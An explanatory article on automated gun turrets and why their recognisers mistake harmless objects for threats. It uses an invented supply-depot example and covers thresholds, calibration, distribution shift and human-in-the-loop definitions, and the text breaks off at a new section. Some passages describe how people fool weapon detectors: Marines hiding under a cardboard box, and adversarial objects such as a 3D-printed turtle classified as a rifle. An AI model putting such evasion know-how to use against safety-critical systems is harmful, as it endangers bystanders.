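# Automated gun turrets that mistake harmless objects for threats

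## What is an automated turret, and how does it decide what is a threat?

An automated turret is a mounted gun whose sensors and software find, classify and track targets, with or without a person approving the shot. The US Navy has used such guns at sea since about 1980 to stop missiles, South Korea and Israel began putting them on borders in the 2000s, and the newest ones shoot at small drones. In all of them, software classifies what the sensors detect as a threat or not, and it is sometimes wrong. When it reports a harmless object or person as a threat, the error is called a false positive.

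In this invented example, a turret with a machine gun and one low-light camera stands beside the gate of a supply depot. It is two in the morning, the depot is shut and the wind is strong. A cardboard box, 80 centimetres long and 50 high, blows off a heap of packaging and tumbles along the ground towards the gate. The turret's software labels it a crawling person. Every score, distance and setting given for this example below is also made up, to show how the turret reaches its decision.

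### Turrets in service

The Phalanx gun on US warships shows why some guns are automated. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, Kunstmann (2025) describes it as a 20 mm Gatling gun that serves as a ship's last protection against anti-ship missiles and aircraft, and that responds automatically, faster than a human can react. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves little time to identify it. The Navy has also adapted Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

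Guns meant for people on the ground came later. In 2006 the South Korean firm Samsung Techwin showed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Published accounts disagree about whether it can fire without an operator. Another South Korean firm, DoDAAM, brought out the heavier Super aEgis II in 2010. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that an operator now had to unlock the gun first because customers had asked for safeguards. Israel installed Sentry Tech, made by Rafael, along the Gaza barrier around 2008. Soldiers watched its cameras and fired it from a control room. These descriptions hold for the years given, and the guns may work differently today because their software is easy to change.

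Bullfrog, made by the Texas firm Allen Control Systems, is the most recent. The company announced on 20 July 2026 that the US Marine Corps had selected it for the Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System, or L-MADIS. The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* describes L-MADIS as a pair of small all-terrain vehicles that detect drones and jam their radio links; Bullfrog is for the drones that jamming does not stop. The Marines are probably getting the version that carries the M240, a 7.62 mm machine gun. Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026) names that version, and Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) notes that the press release linked to it. However, Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*,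 a report for the defence publisher Janes, called the variant unclear after the company left questions unanswered. By the company's figures, the M240 version weighs about 300 pounds (136 kg), fires up to 850 rounds a minute and is effective to 800 metres.

If TechSpot is right, Bullfrog does nearly all of the work itself. It detects, identifies, tracks and acquires a target, then presents it to an operator, who approves the shot. The company markets Bullfrog against drones, but its own footage shows the gun switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. When reporters raised this, according to TechSpot, the company said that Bullfrog can identify and target people but that "robust software protections" prevent it from engaging them without human oversight.

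Other accounts describe the arrangement differently. Mathews (2025), writing in *Fortune*, says the software identifies targets and aims so that a human can shoot. The Firearm Blog says Bullfrog has both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, but that an operator authorises every engagement. Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which usually means much weaker control than approving each shot. These descriptions cannot all be accurate for one configuration. The maker's word "software" may explain the disagreement. If the need for approval is a setting and not a physical limit, the same gun could run with or without it, and a reporter's description would depend on which mode the company had in mind. This is a guess, though it is consistent with the gun having two modes.

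### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The three phrases differ in what happens when the human does nothing. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that shot, so if the operator at the depot dozes off, the gun does not fire at the box. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon fires by itself unless a supervisor stops it, so it would fire at the box while the operator slept. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody is in a position to stop the weapon once it is running.

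The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to human-supervised autonomous weapons and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous weapons. The glossary of the underlying policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation. On-the-loop weapons therefore count as autonomous under the directive, even though a supervisor can stop them.

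The definition of "semi-autonomous" allows software to do more than most readers will expect. The weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. But the software may find, track and identify targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones selected and time the shot. Bullfrog, as its maker describes it, clearly fits this definition. The depot turret would also fit if a guard had to press a button before it fired on the box, even though the software alone had identified the box as a person.

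For a semi-autonomous weapon, the U.S. Department of Defense lets a person approve a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of targets. If a depot commander approved "anybody who crawls up to the gate tonight" at dusk and left the weapon to fire without further approval, it would not count as semi-autonomous.

The directive also treats guns aimed at people more strictly than guns aimed at things. Autonomous weapons ordinarily need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against a sudden or overwhelming attack are exempt if they select only *materiel* targets, meaning equipment such as incoming rockets or drones. This exempts a land-based Phalanx but not the depot turret run on the loop and set to look for people. The review can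 still be waived in cases of urgent military need.

None of these terms is settled outside the directive, and the Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the loop phrases are appealing but treats them as a simplification that conveys some direct human involvement without specifying how much. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants the Pentagon's definitions updated, arguing that nobody can agree what "autonomous weapons" means. Practice may also be changing while the terms stay the same. A Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a non-public targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that foresees a change from systems in which a human initiates actions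 to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". This is roughly a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in reply that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### The box's path from camera to trigger

The depot turret goes through seven steps: image, candidate region, class scores, threshold, track, threat rules, and permission to fire. Real products differ in detail and makers publish little, but most systems that recognise objects in video have something like the first five steps, and a weapon has to add something like the last two. Each step passes on less information than it received, and later steps cannot recover what was lost, so very little information about the box remains by the end.

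The camera first turns light into a grid of numbers, with one or a few for each pixel. If the view is 40 degrees wide and 1,920 pixels across, it covers a strip about 73 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres. Each metre gets roughly 26 pixels, so the box covers a patch of about 21 by 13 pixels. The system has not yet identified the patch, but much of the information about the box is already lost. The camera does not record the box's weight, its stiffness or the sound of cardboard scraping on tarmac, and lettering three centimetres high on its side is less than one pixel tall.

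The *recogniser*, the software that locates objects in sensor data and assigns each to a class, then marks out candidate regions, which are rectangles that probably contain an object. Some recognisers draw the rectangles first and classify the contents afterwards, while others do both in one pass. Both kinds tend to produce several overlapping rectangles for a single object, so the software usually keeps the one with the best score and deletes its neighbours. When this fails, the software reports two or three objects where there is one. The guide to Timelapse, a program for sorting pictures from wildlife cameras, lists such overlapping and conflicting detections as a separate category of error called ambiguity.

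The rectangle leaves out the box's surroundings. The heap of packaging that the box came from is thirty metres upwind, with more cardboard sliding off the top. A human guard who glanced at the heap would probably stop worrying. The recogniser may use some of the pixels just outside the rectangle, but the later steps receive only the rectangle, its position and its label.

The recogniser then labels the contents of the rectangle, using only the classes on a list. The list can be short. MegaDetector, a civilian model for wildlife cameras, detects animals, people and vehicles but does not distinguish between species. The depot turret in this example has the same three classes plus a fourth, "nothing of interest". For each class, the recogniser computes a raw number that is higher the more the patch resembles that class's training examples. At one moment as the box tumbles, the numbers are 2.4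 for person, 1.0 for animal, 0.2 for nothing of interest and −0.5 for vehicle.

A common way to turn these into scores between 0 and 1 is the softmax function. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total:

person = e^2.4 ÷ (e^2.4 + e^1.0 + e^0.2 + e^−0.5) = 11.02 ÷ 15.57 = 0.71

The same calculation gives animal 0.17, nothing 0.08 and vehicle 0.04. The 0.71 is the *confidence score*, which does not necessarily mean that 71 out of 100 such patches are people. The right answer, "box", is not on the list, so it cannot receive a score. The best available result was a high score for "nothing".

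The function also discards something that one might want to keep. Take 5 away from all four raw numbers, so that the patch now resembles every class much less than before, and the scores come out exactly the same, because the division cancels the change. Softmax keeps the comparison between the classes and drops the overall strength of the resemblance. (Many recognisers score each class separately instead, so that the scores need not add up to 1 and can all be low together. That avoids this particular loss. It does not put "box" on the list.)

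The *threshold* is the confidence score above which the system raises an alarm or treats an object as a target. The depot's threshold is 0.60, so a score of 0.71 is high enough. The system doesn't use the score after this check. It passes on a patch that scored 0.61 or 0.99 simply as "person", and doesn't pass on one that scored 0.59.

Someone chose the threshold of 0.60, and every possible setting has drawbacks. Suppose the box never scores above 0.73 as it rolls. A threshold of 0.75 would then stop the system from ever reporting it as a threat. But if a real intruder, lying flat on his stomach in poor light, scores 0.67, the higher threshold would exclude him too. This would be a *false negative*, a real threat that the system reports as harmless or does not report at all. No threshold can catch the intruder and always exclude the box, because the box sometimes scores higher than he does.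 The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off in its directive. It asks designers to minimise failures, and explains that this means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. It does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by "never engaging targets". The Department leaves others to decide what level is acceptable.

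A single image is weak evidence, so the software links sightings over time into a *track*, a record of sightings treated as the same object. The depot turret takes one image a second and confirms a track when at least five of eight images score above the 0.60 threshold. The box turns as it rolls, and its "person" scores are 0.44, 0.71, 0.66, 0.38, 0.69, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.70. Six of the eight are above the threshold, so the turret confirms the track and labels it "person".

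This step is good at removing flicker. If each look at an empty patch of road had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false detection, five or more false detections in eight looks would occur about once in 2,300 tries. But the looks at the box are not independent. The cardboard, camera and recogniser are the same each second, so whatever misled the software at one look is likely to be there at the next. The step has also discarded the two looks, scored 0.44 and 0.38, in which the box looked least like a person, and a human analyst might have wanted to study those. It has added motion to the track, which now records the object as 94 metres away and approaching at 0.8 metres a second, about the speed of somebody crawling quickly.

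Once the system has labelled a track as a moving person, it applies threat rules to decide whether there is a reason to shoot. The depot's three rules check whether the person is inside the marked strip that runs 100 metres out from the gate, whether the person is moving towards the gate faster than 0.3 metres a second, and whether the time is between ten at night and five in the morning. The box meets all three conditions. Each rule has tested its own condition correctly, but none checks whether the track is really a person, so the rules treat a mislabelled object exactly as they would a real person.

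In some places, one rule is almost enough to identify a threat. The SGR-A1 was meant for a strip of land where almost nobody has any reason to be, so a person's presence nearly sufficed. Presence is a weaker sign of a threat at a depot gate, where drivers get lost, guards step out to smoke, and neighbours cut across with the dog. The rules leave out the information that would distinguish these people from attackers, such as who they are, what they want, whether they are carrying anything and whether they have their hands up.

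The last step is permission to fire, which depends on the degree of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a guard sees a rectangle on a screen marked "person" and approves or refuses the shot. With a human on the loop, the turret will fire unless the guard stops it, and the guard has perhaps a few seconds to do so. With a human out of the loop, the turret fires whenever its rules allow. In the first two arrangements, the guard's decision depends heavily on what the screen shows. If it shows live video of the whole scene, the guard can see some of what the earlier steps discarded, including the heap of packaging. If it shows only a cropped rectangle and a label, the guard has hardly more information than the threat rules used.

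### Written rules and learned classes

That chain uses two quite different kinds of software. A person wrote the threat rules as sentences, but nobody wrote out how the recogniser should identify a person.

Written rules are the older method, and they work especially well for Phalanx because very few things over open sea fly fast and straight at a warship. Its radar measures where a contact is, how fast it is closing and whether its path leads to the ship, and the software compares those measurements with limits that engineers and crew have set. Anybody with access to the limits can work out in advance which objects will satisfy them. Phalanx and the larger Patriot missile system have both engaged friendly aircraft by mistake, but when a rule-based system fires on the wrong object, an investigator can usually find the condition that the object met.

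The same approach works poorly at the depot gate. Speed can't distinguish a person from a dog or a windblown box, because all three move at around a metre a second. A minimum height of 1.4 metres works better because it would exclude the box, but it would also exclude anyone crawling, and an attacker has an obvious reason to crawl. Programmers can add exceptions for low shapes, then for low shapes that roll, but decades of writing such lists did not produce a reliable detector of people.

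A learned classifier works from examples rather than a written description of what a person or a drone looks like. Developers collect a very large number of images that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the software, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels most of the time. According to International Finance, Bullfrog's software learned from a database of millions of annotated images. This method can recognise people who are crawling, half hidden behind a wall or wearing ponchos, provided that the training images included enough of them. But the definition it learns is spread across all the numbers, so nobody can find and correct a single line of code that made it mistake the box for a person. The practical way to learn what the definition covers is to try the software on more images.

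The depot turret, like many real systems that recognise objects before acting on them, applies written rules to the output of a learned classifier. The rules set the depth of the strip at 100 metres, the start of the night at ten and the speed limit at 0.3 metres a second, and an inspector could check them in an afternoon. Even a sound inspection of the rules would not have saved the box, because the mistake was in the label the classifier gave it.

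### Right answers, wrong answers and three different mistakes

An object in front of the gate either is a threat or is not, and the turret either reports a threat or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Turret reports a threat | Turret reports no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The object is a threat** | True positive: an armed intruder crawls up and the turret raises the alarm | False negative: the intruder crawls up and the turret stays silent |
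| **The object is harmless** | False positive: the turret takes the box for a crawling person | True negative: the box rolls past and the turret ignores it |

The false negative rate is the share of real threats that the system misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless objects that it reports as threats. Neither can be worked out from the other. For example, a turret that reported every moving object as a threat would have a false negative rate of zero, however many harmless objects it reported. International Finance relays a claim that Bullfrog's false negative rate is under 2 per cent, but doesn't describe the test behind it. Even if the figure is right, it covers only the drones that the system missed, not the birds it mistook for drones.

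"False positive" is also an awkward term, because people who build recognisers often use it more narrowly. In Timelapse, a false positive is a detection where nothing is there, and an object that the software finds but labels wrongly is an "incorrect identification". The box would not count as a false positive under that definition, because something really was on the road, but a person deciding whether to trust a gun would plainly call it one. The wider meaning, a harmless object or person reported as a threat, is the useful one for a weapon, but it covers three mistakes that happen at different points in the chain.

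The turret may detect an object where there is none. For example, the recogniser may draw a rectangle around the reflection of headlights on a wet road or a bright smear caused by a sensor fault. The error arises in the image or the candidate region. The tracking step rejects many of these false detections because it requires an object to appear in at least five of eight looks, which a half-second reflection will not do.

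The system may also detect a real object but misidentify it, as with the box. The object's persistence reinforces this error, because the system keeps detecting something that looks somewhat like a person until it firmly confirms the track.

The remaining mistake can happen even when the turret recognises an object correctly. Suppose a lorry driver whose phone has died walks up to the gate at two in the morning to ask for help. The recogniser correctly labels him a person, with a score of 0.97. Because he is inside the strip, moving towards the gate, and it is after ten, the turret reports a threat, although he is harmless. A sharper camera, a better recogniser or a higher threshold would not help, because the label is already correct. The error is in the step from "this is a person" to "this is a person we may attack". That step depends on facts such as membership of an armed force, hostile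 acts and surrender, which the law uses to determine a person's status. A camera can occasionally detect some of these, from a uniform or a pair of raised hands, but many it cannot detect at all. The maker of Bullfrog spoke of safeguards that cover "human combatants", but "combatant" is a legal category, and nothing guarantees that it corresponds to any visible difference in the image.

The U.S. Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Firing at a reflection, the box or the driver would all count, although the first two would hurt no one.

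## Why would it take a box for a person, or a person for a box?

The recogniser at the depot gate compares a small patch of pixels with patterns it learned from labelled pictures, and either can cause a mistake. The patch may hold too little detail or show heat in misleading places. The learned patterns may leave out boxes, include the background along with the person, or come from pictures unlike the scene at the gate. Wrong answers often come with high scores, which makes them more harmful. The same faults can also make the recogniser miss a real person, as happened in the best-known test of a military recogniser against a cardboard box.

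### Too few pixels

An object twice as far away covers half as many pixels in each direction, and at a great enough distance a box and a crouching man look the same. Engineers estimate that distance with the *Johnson criteria*, which the US Army scientist John Johnson presented in 1958. He had observers look at scale models of targets through night-vision equipment and recorded how much detail they needed for each task. He measured detail in *cycles*. A cycle is one dark line and one light line that the observer can just tell apart, and a digital image needs at least two pixels for each one.

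*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, lists the number of cycles across the target at which observers succeeded half the time. The pixel counts in the last column are double those numbers.

| Task | What the observer can tell | Cycles for a 50% chance | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 | 2 |
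| Orientation | Which way it lies or faces | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Recognition | Its class, such as jeep or tank | 4.0 | 8 |
| Identification | Which member of the class it is | 6.4 | about 13 |

The report also gives a formula for other amounts of detail. Divide the cycles available by the cycles needed for a 50 per cent chance, and call the result r. The chance of success, with unlimited time to look, is:

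P = r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

At 100 metres the depot camera puts 21 by 13 pixels on the box. The shorter side gives 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 cycles. Recognition needs 4.0, so r is 1.63, E is 3.84, and an observer has about an 87 per cent chance of recognising what kind of object it is. At 300 metres only 4.3 pixels cover the shorter side, so r drops to 0.54 and the chance to 13 per cent. These percentages are rough. Leachtenauer, in a paper for the optics society SPIE, notes that some versions of the formula use a fixed exponent of 1.73, which would reduce the 87 per cent to 70.

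The depot's threat rules apply only within 100 metres, so a shortage of pixels cannot be the whole explanation. A guard with the same picture in good conditions would probably have told the box from a person. But the pixel criteria describe human observers, and *Thermal cameras* (2021), by the camera maker Axis, warns that software may need more pixels than a person does to work reliably. The viewing angle also matters. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which how well people identified the same type of aircraft changed significantly with the angle, and the box was at a new angle each time it was seen.

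Axis works its own example with a 60 mm lens and a person 0.75 metres wide. Six pixels cover the person at 300 metres, enough for recognition, and 1.5 pixels at 1,200 metres, enough for detection. Between those distances, an observer will usually see that something is there and usually fail to tell what it is. An 80-centimetre box is almost exactly the same target as Axis's person. (Axis's pixel counts are lower than those in the table because there are two versions of the criteria. Leachtenauer shows that one counts cycles across the target's shortest dimension and the other across an average of its dimensions, which needs 0.75, 3 and 6 cycles. Axis's numbers match the average.)

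A "recognition range" of 300 metres in a brochure means that a human observer has an even chance of recognising the target at that distance in clear air. The thermal-camera maker Leonardo DRS acknowledges that the theory behind such ranges was developed for military vehicles, and that the industry applies it to people by convention because it works reasonably well most of the time. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that designers remember a simple rule about four pixels on the target but forget its conditions.

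### Weak or misleading heat

The depot turret has only a low-light camera. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so warm things stand out from cold ones, even in complete darkness. An empty box at two in the morning is about as warm as the air around it, so a thermal camera might well have prevented this mistake, though it would have caused others.

People do not always look warm to a thermal camera. According to Axis, the Johnson criteria assume a difference of at least 2 °C between the object and its background. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, point out that heavy clothing, or a warm surface behind the person, can remove the contrast so that the detector loses the target. They also say that most systems convert the temperature readings to shades of grey and discard the temperatures. If the software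 then stretches the greys to fit each scene, a drain cover at 9 °C on tarmac at 4 °C may be the brightest thing in the picture when nobody is there. The recogniser receives only the brightness, so it cannot reject the drain cover as far too cold to be a person.

Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, found this confusion in 2,898 thermal images taken from drones. Pavement and vehicles that retain heat can look much like a pedestrian at low resolution. The median person in their images covered 12 by 19 pixels, close to the size of the depot's box stood on end. In the third of images where people stood out least from their surroundings, 78.6 per cent of the software's detections were false. Many of those detections had low scores and a threshold would remove them, so this figure is not the false-alarm rate of a working system.

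Weather can make the picture worse. According to Axis, fog can halve the heat radiation that reaches the camera from an object 300 metres away, and rain evens out temperatures across the background. Sunshine increases contrast because different materials warm at different rates. The company tells installers to keep branches and flags out of view, since they move in the wind, and to mount the camera firmly so that its own swaying does not register as movement. Loose cardboard poses a similar problem, but installers can't control where the wind blows it.

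### No class for boxes

The depot's recogniser labels each image "person", "animal", "vehicle" or "nothing of interest". Training divides all possible images into regions, one for each class, so every image gets one of these labels even if nothing like it appeared in training. The developers' examples determine the borders between regions only near images similar to those examples. If none of the training pictures showed a box blowing along a road, the examples did not determine the border near such an image, and the box was classified as a person more or less by accident. The box is an *unknown object*, meaning an object of a kind that was not among the classes used in training.

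The classifier may not label a box "nothing of interest" if its training examples for that class show only things like empty tarmac, bushes and shadows. The developers could add a class for boxes, but they would then need others for pallets, tarpaulins, wheelie bins, escaped balloons and an endless list of other harmless things. Methods for rejecting unknown objects exist, but they have drawbacks.

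A sales demonstration in October 2020 included a mistake similar to the depot's. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a video in which an executive of a military sensor company was showing that his targeting algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the software marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. This is one moment in one video, and it is unclear whether the mark meant "attack this" or only "something is here". Still, the software marked a tree as a target, even though a tree resembles a vehicle no more than a box resembles a person.

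Newer recognisers depend less on a fixed list of categories. A *vision-language model* learns from pictures paired with text and can compare an image with any description someone types, so the depot could add "cardboard box" without collecting new pictures. Developers call a detector that accepts any typed description "open-vocabulary". Zhang and colleagues mention one called Thermal-Det, which transfers this ability from a detector for colour images to one for thermal images.

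A model that has a word for a box may still score "crawling person" higher than "cardboard box" on a dim patch of 273 pixels, and its success at describing clear photographs is weak evidence that it would not. A model that learns from text can also make an error that older recognisers could not, which is to classify an object by the writing in the image. Popular Science mentions an experiment in which a paper label reading "iPod" led a recogniser to classify an apple as an iPod. The recogniser was CLIP, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. Freight boxes have a lot of writing on them, though the depot's camera could not resolve the small print at 100 metres.

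### Backgrounds as shortcuts

Training keeps any pattern that helps the recogniser's answers match the labels, whether or not the pattern belongs to the object. Suppose the developers filmed volunteers crawling over tarmac at night, and took most of their "nothing of interest" pictures on grass by day. Tarmac and darkness would then separate the two classes about as well as arms and legs, and would be easier to detect. The recogniser could do very well on more pictures from the same filming sessions but have learned little about people. This is called *shortcut learning*, and it would explain how a box on dark tarmac could score 0.71 for "person".

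To test how much the background matters, Zhang and Su cut the pixels of a person out of one thermal image, pasted them unchanged into another, and compared the detector's scores. Moving a person from a scene where people stood out weakly to one where they stood out strongly raised the score by an average of 0.15 over 44 cases. Moves in the opposite direction lowered it by an average of 0.11 over 36 cases. Both figures allow for the effect of pasting, which the researchers measured by moving people between similar scenes.

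The box would have been saved if each of its eight scores had been 0.11 lower. At most two would then have been above the threshold, so the turret would never have confirmed the track. On different ground, the same box might have rolled to the gate without being reported.

Some of that change may not come from a shortcut, however. A person may really stand out more or less against a new background, and a sensible detector should respond to that. Another experiment by Zhang and Su gives better evidence. They trained one detector on ordinary images and another on images in which they had changed the brightness of each small block separately, which broke the usual relation between people and their surroundings. The background contributed almost nothing to finding people, since average precision (a common measure of detection quality, where 1 is perfect) was 0.928 with ordinary images and 0.925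 with the altered images. But it made the scores less trustworthy in low-contrast scenes, where the mismatch between scores and correctness was 0.073 after ordinary training and 0.049 after training on the altered images.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

A recogniser can also come to depend on the way people move. The standard example comes from the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon policy analyst. Squad X, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, aimed in part to warn a squad when people approached it. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system so that its engineers could collect training data. On the seventh day, the Marines put the robot carrying the sensor in the middle of a traffic circle and played a game in which any of them who could touch it without being detected would win.

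All eight Marines won, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes how five of them did it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more approached under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, said you could hear them giggling the whole time. Another stripped a fir tree and walked up behind it. The published retellings leave out how the other three did it. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) quotes Scharre's explanation that the system had learned to detect humans walking, and these humans were doing something else.

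The story rests on one second-hand account, Scharre's report of what Root told him. The retellings give no date, scores or threshold, and they differ in small details. For example, a profile of Scharre from WashU, the university where he studied, puts the somersaults at 300 yards. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the test appeared to be of an early prototype, and that in the next experiment the team's detection ability "exceeded expectations" in a much harder environment. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is even less of a guide to what AI can do in 2026.

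The error was also the opposite of the depot's, a false negative in which real people approached and the system reported nobody. But the same cause could as easily have produced a false positive. Training on six days of walking Marines determined what the software would recognize as a walking person, but not how it would label everything else. It didn't label a moving box as a person, but with other training pictures it could have.

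The engineers could retrain the recogniser on film of people creeping under boxes, labelled "person". It would then catch the Marines, but it would also report the depot's empty box as a person, because at 94 metres a box with two Marines under it looks a lot like an empty box blown by the wind. Adding pictures of empty boxes labelled "nothing of interest" would help only if the camera could see some difference between the two, such as a boot or a steady course that the wind would not keep.

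### When the world differs from the training pictures

The Marines exploited a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a recogniser was trained on and those in which it is used. Such a shift can also cause errors without anyone exploiting it, as a season of strong wind might at the depot.

An experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets failed a test even though no opponent was trying to fool it. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) picked up that December, describes the test. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, and then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said that the program was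 accurate perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The test does not give a false positive rate, because Simpson was using round numbers in a talk and "accurate" could cover both missed missiles and wrong labels. Defense One describes the program as an experiment, though Military Times has since written that it scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which makes it sound like a system in the field. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot cited by Defense One, traces such failures to training data that contain too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle are harder to get than footage of pedestrians, which makers of driverless cars can film themselves.

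Detectors have improved a great deal since then, at least on pictures like those they were trained on. *YOLOatr* (2025) presents software for recognising targets in thermal images and reports accuracy of up to 99.6 per cent at distances of up to 5,000 metres. It also mentions "the difficult problem of decorrelated testing", presumably meaning tests on pictures that have little in common with the training set. The reported accuracy does not show how well the software would work at a depot gate.

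*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports another high score. YOLOv9, a recent detector, was adapted with 7,160 thermal street images and tested on 3,068 others. Its average precision for people was an excellent 0.98 on the training images and 0.95 on the test images. But all the images came from one model of camera on the streets and highways of Santa Barbara, California, between November and May, and the labels covered only people, dogs, cars and bicycles. The test shows that the detector works on new images from the same setting, but the 0.95 does not apply to a new object in a new place, such as a cardboard box in a gale.

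Even a change in air temperature can be a shift. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Okuda and others, who found that a detector trained on one range of temperatures did worse at others, and that training on a mixture restored its accuracy. Some shifts happen after a system has passed its tests. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a war. The paper argues this without measurements, but the point is hard to dispute. A depot might cause such a shift just by changing its packaging supplier.

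### A wrong answer with a high score

The system's 90 per cent confidence bothered Simpson most about the Air Force test. A mistake scored at 0.90 will pass almost any threshold. A recogniser that is usually wrong is useless, but it is fairly safe if its scores are low, because the threshold will discard most of what it reports.

*Calibration* is how closely confidence scores match the frequency of correct answers. In a well-calibrated recogniser, about 71 of every 100 patches with a score of 0.71 for "person" are people. The Air Force program's scores averaged 90 percent, but 25 percent of its answers were correct, a gap of 65 percentage points. Researchers usually summarise such gaps with the *expected calibration error*, a single number that is zero when calibration is perfect. To calculate it, they sort the answers into groups by score, compare each group's average score with its share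 of correct answers, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

Recent detectors do much better than the Air Force program did, but they are not reliably calibrated. Zhang and colleagues built several versions of a thermal person detector that used the temperature contrast between a person and the surroundings in different ways. When the detector received each person's true contrast in real degrees, the expected calibration error was 0.142. When the researchers disrupted either the matching of contrasts to people or the temperature scale, the error was only about 0.05, so more accurate physical information had made the scores less well calibrated. This odd result comes from one detector design, but it suggests that a better sensor will not automatically improve calibration.

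Scores can be too low as well as too high. Before anyone can say how often a detector is right, somebody has to define "right", and the usual rule is that the software's rectangle must overlap the true one by at least half. (Overlap here means the area the two share, divided by the total area they cover together.) Zhang and Su show that the rule breaks down for tiny objects. Take a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, and shift the rectangle 2 pixels sideways and 1 up:

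overlap = (2 × 11) ÷ (48 + 48 − 22) = 22 ÷ 74 = 0.30

The rule counts this as a miss, although the rectangle is clearly on the person. The same shift on the depot's box, which measures 21 by 13 pixels, gives 0.72 and passes. Zhang and Su found that training a detector to match its confidence to this rule lowered scores that should have been high. At a gate, this can leave a distant intruder's score below the threshold. The depot's staff might respond by lowering the threshold, but then more boxes would score above it too.

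A recogniser can be well calibrated overall and still mistake boxes for people. Suppose that 1,000 patches in a test set score about 0.70 and 700 of them are people, so the calibration at that score is perfect. If 20 of the other 300 are cardboard boxes, the recogniser was wrong about every box it scored that high, but nobody could tell from the overall calibration figure. That figure is an average over everything in the test, and windblown boxes are rare in most tests. Calibration also tends to fail when conditions change, as the Air Force found, so a laboratory figure may not hold when the turret is in use at the gate.

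### Objects made to be misread

All these errors can happen by accident, but people can also cause them on purpose. In a famous example, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a specially designed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard image classifier of the time labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was right in 2. To a person it still looked like a turtle. The researchers had picked "rifle" at random from the classifier's list of labels. They also made a baseball that the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 out of 100 photographs.

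The turtle example is old, and it is poor evidence about accidents. The researchers had full access to the classifier and designed the turtle's pattern to fool it. When they printed the same turtle without the pattern, the classifier identified it correctly every time. Wind and rain are extremely unlikely to produce such a pattern on a cardboard box.

It does show that a learned class may have little in common with the human idea of the thing, and that the depot's five-in-eight rule does little to stop a persistent error. An object classified as "rifle" in 82 per cent of independent looks would pass that rule about 96 per cent of the time.

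Newer software still has this problem. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* mainly targeted YOLOv9, then tested the same objects on a range of other current detectors. In principle, anyone who can learn how a recogniser responds, through access to it or repeated trials, can look for objects it misclassifies. They could look for a false negative to get past the gun, as the Marines did, or a false positive to make it waste ammunition or shoot a bystander in front of cameras.

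## How often would it be wrong?

The share of alarms that are false depends on both the recogniser's accuracy and how rare real threats are. At a gate where far fewer than one in a thousand passing objects are threats, a turret that correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of harmless objects would still be wrong almost every time it reported a threat.

### Why most alarms would be false

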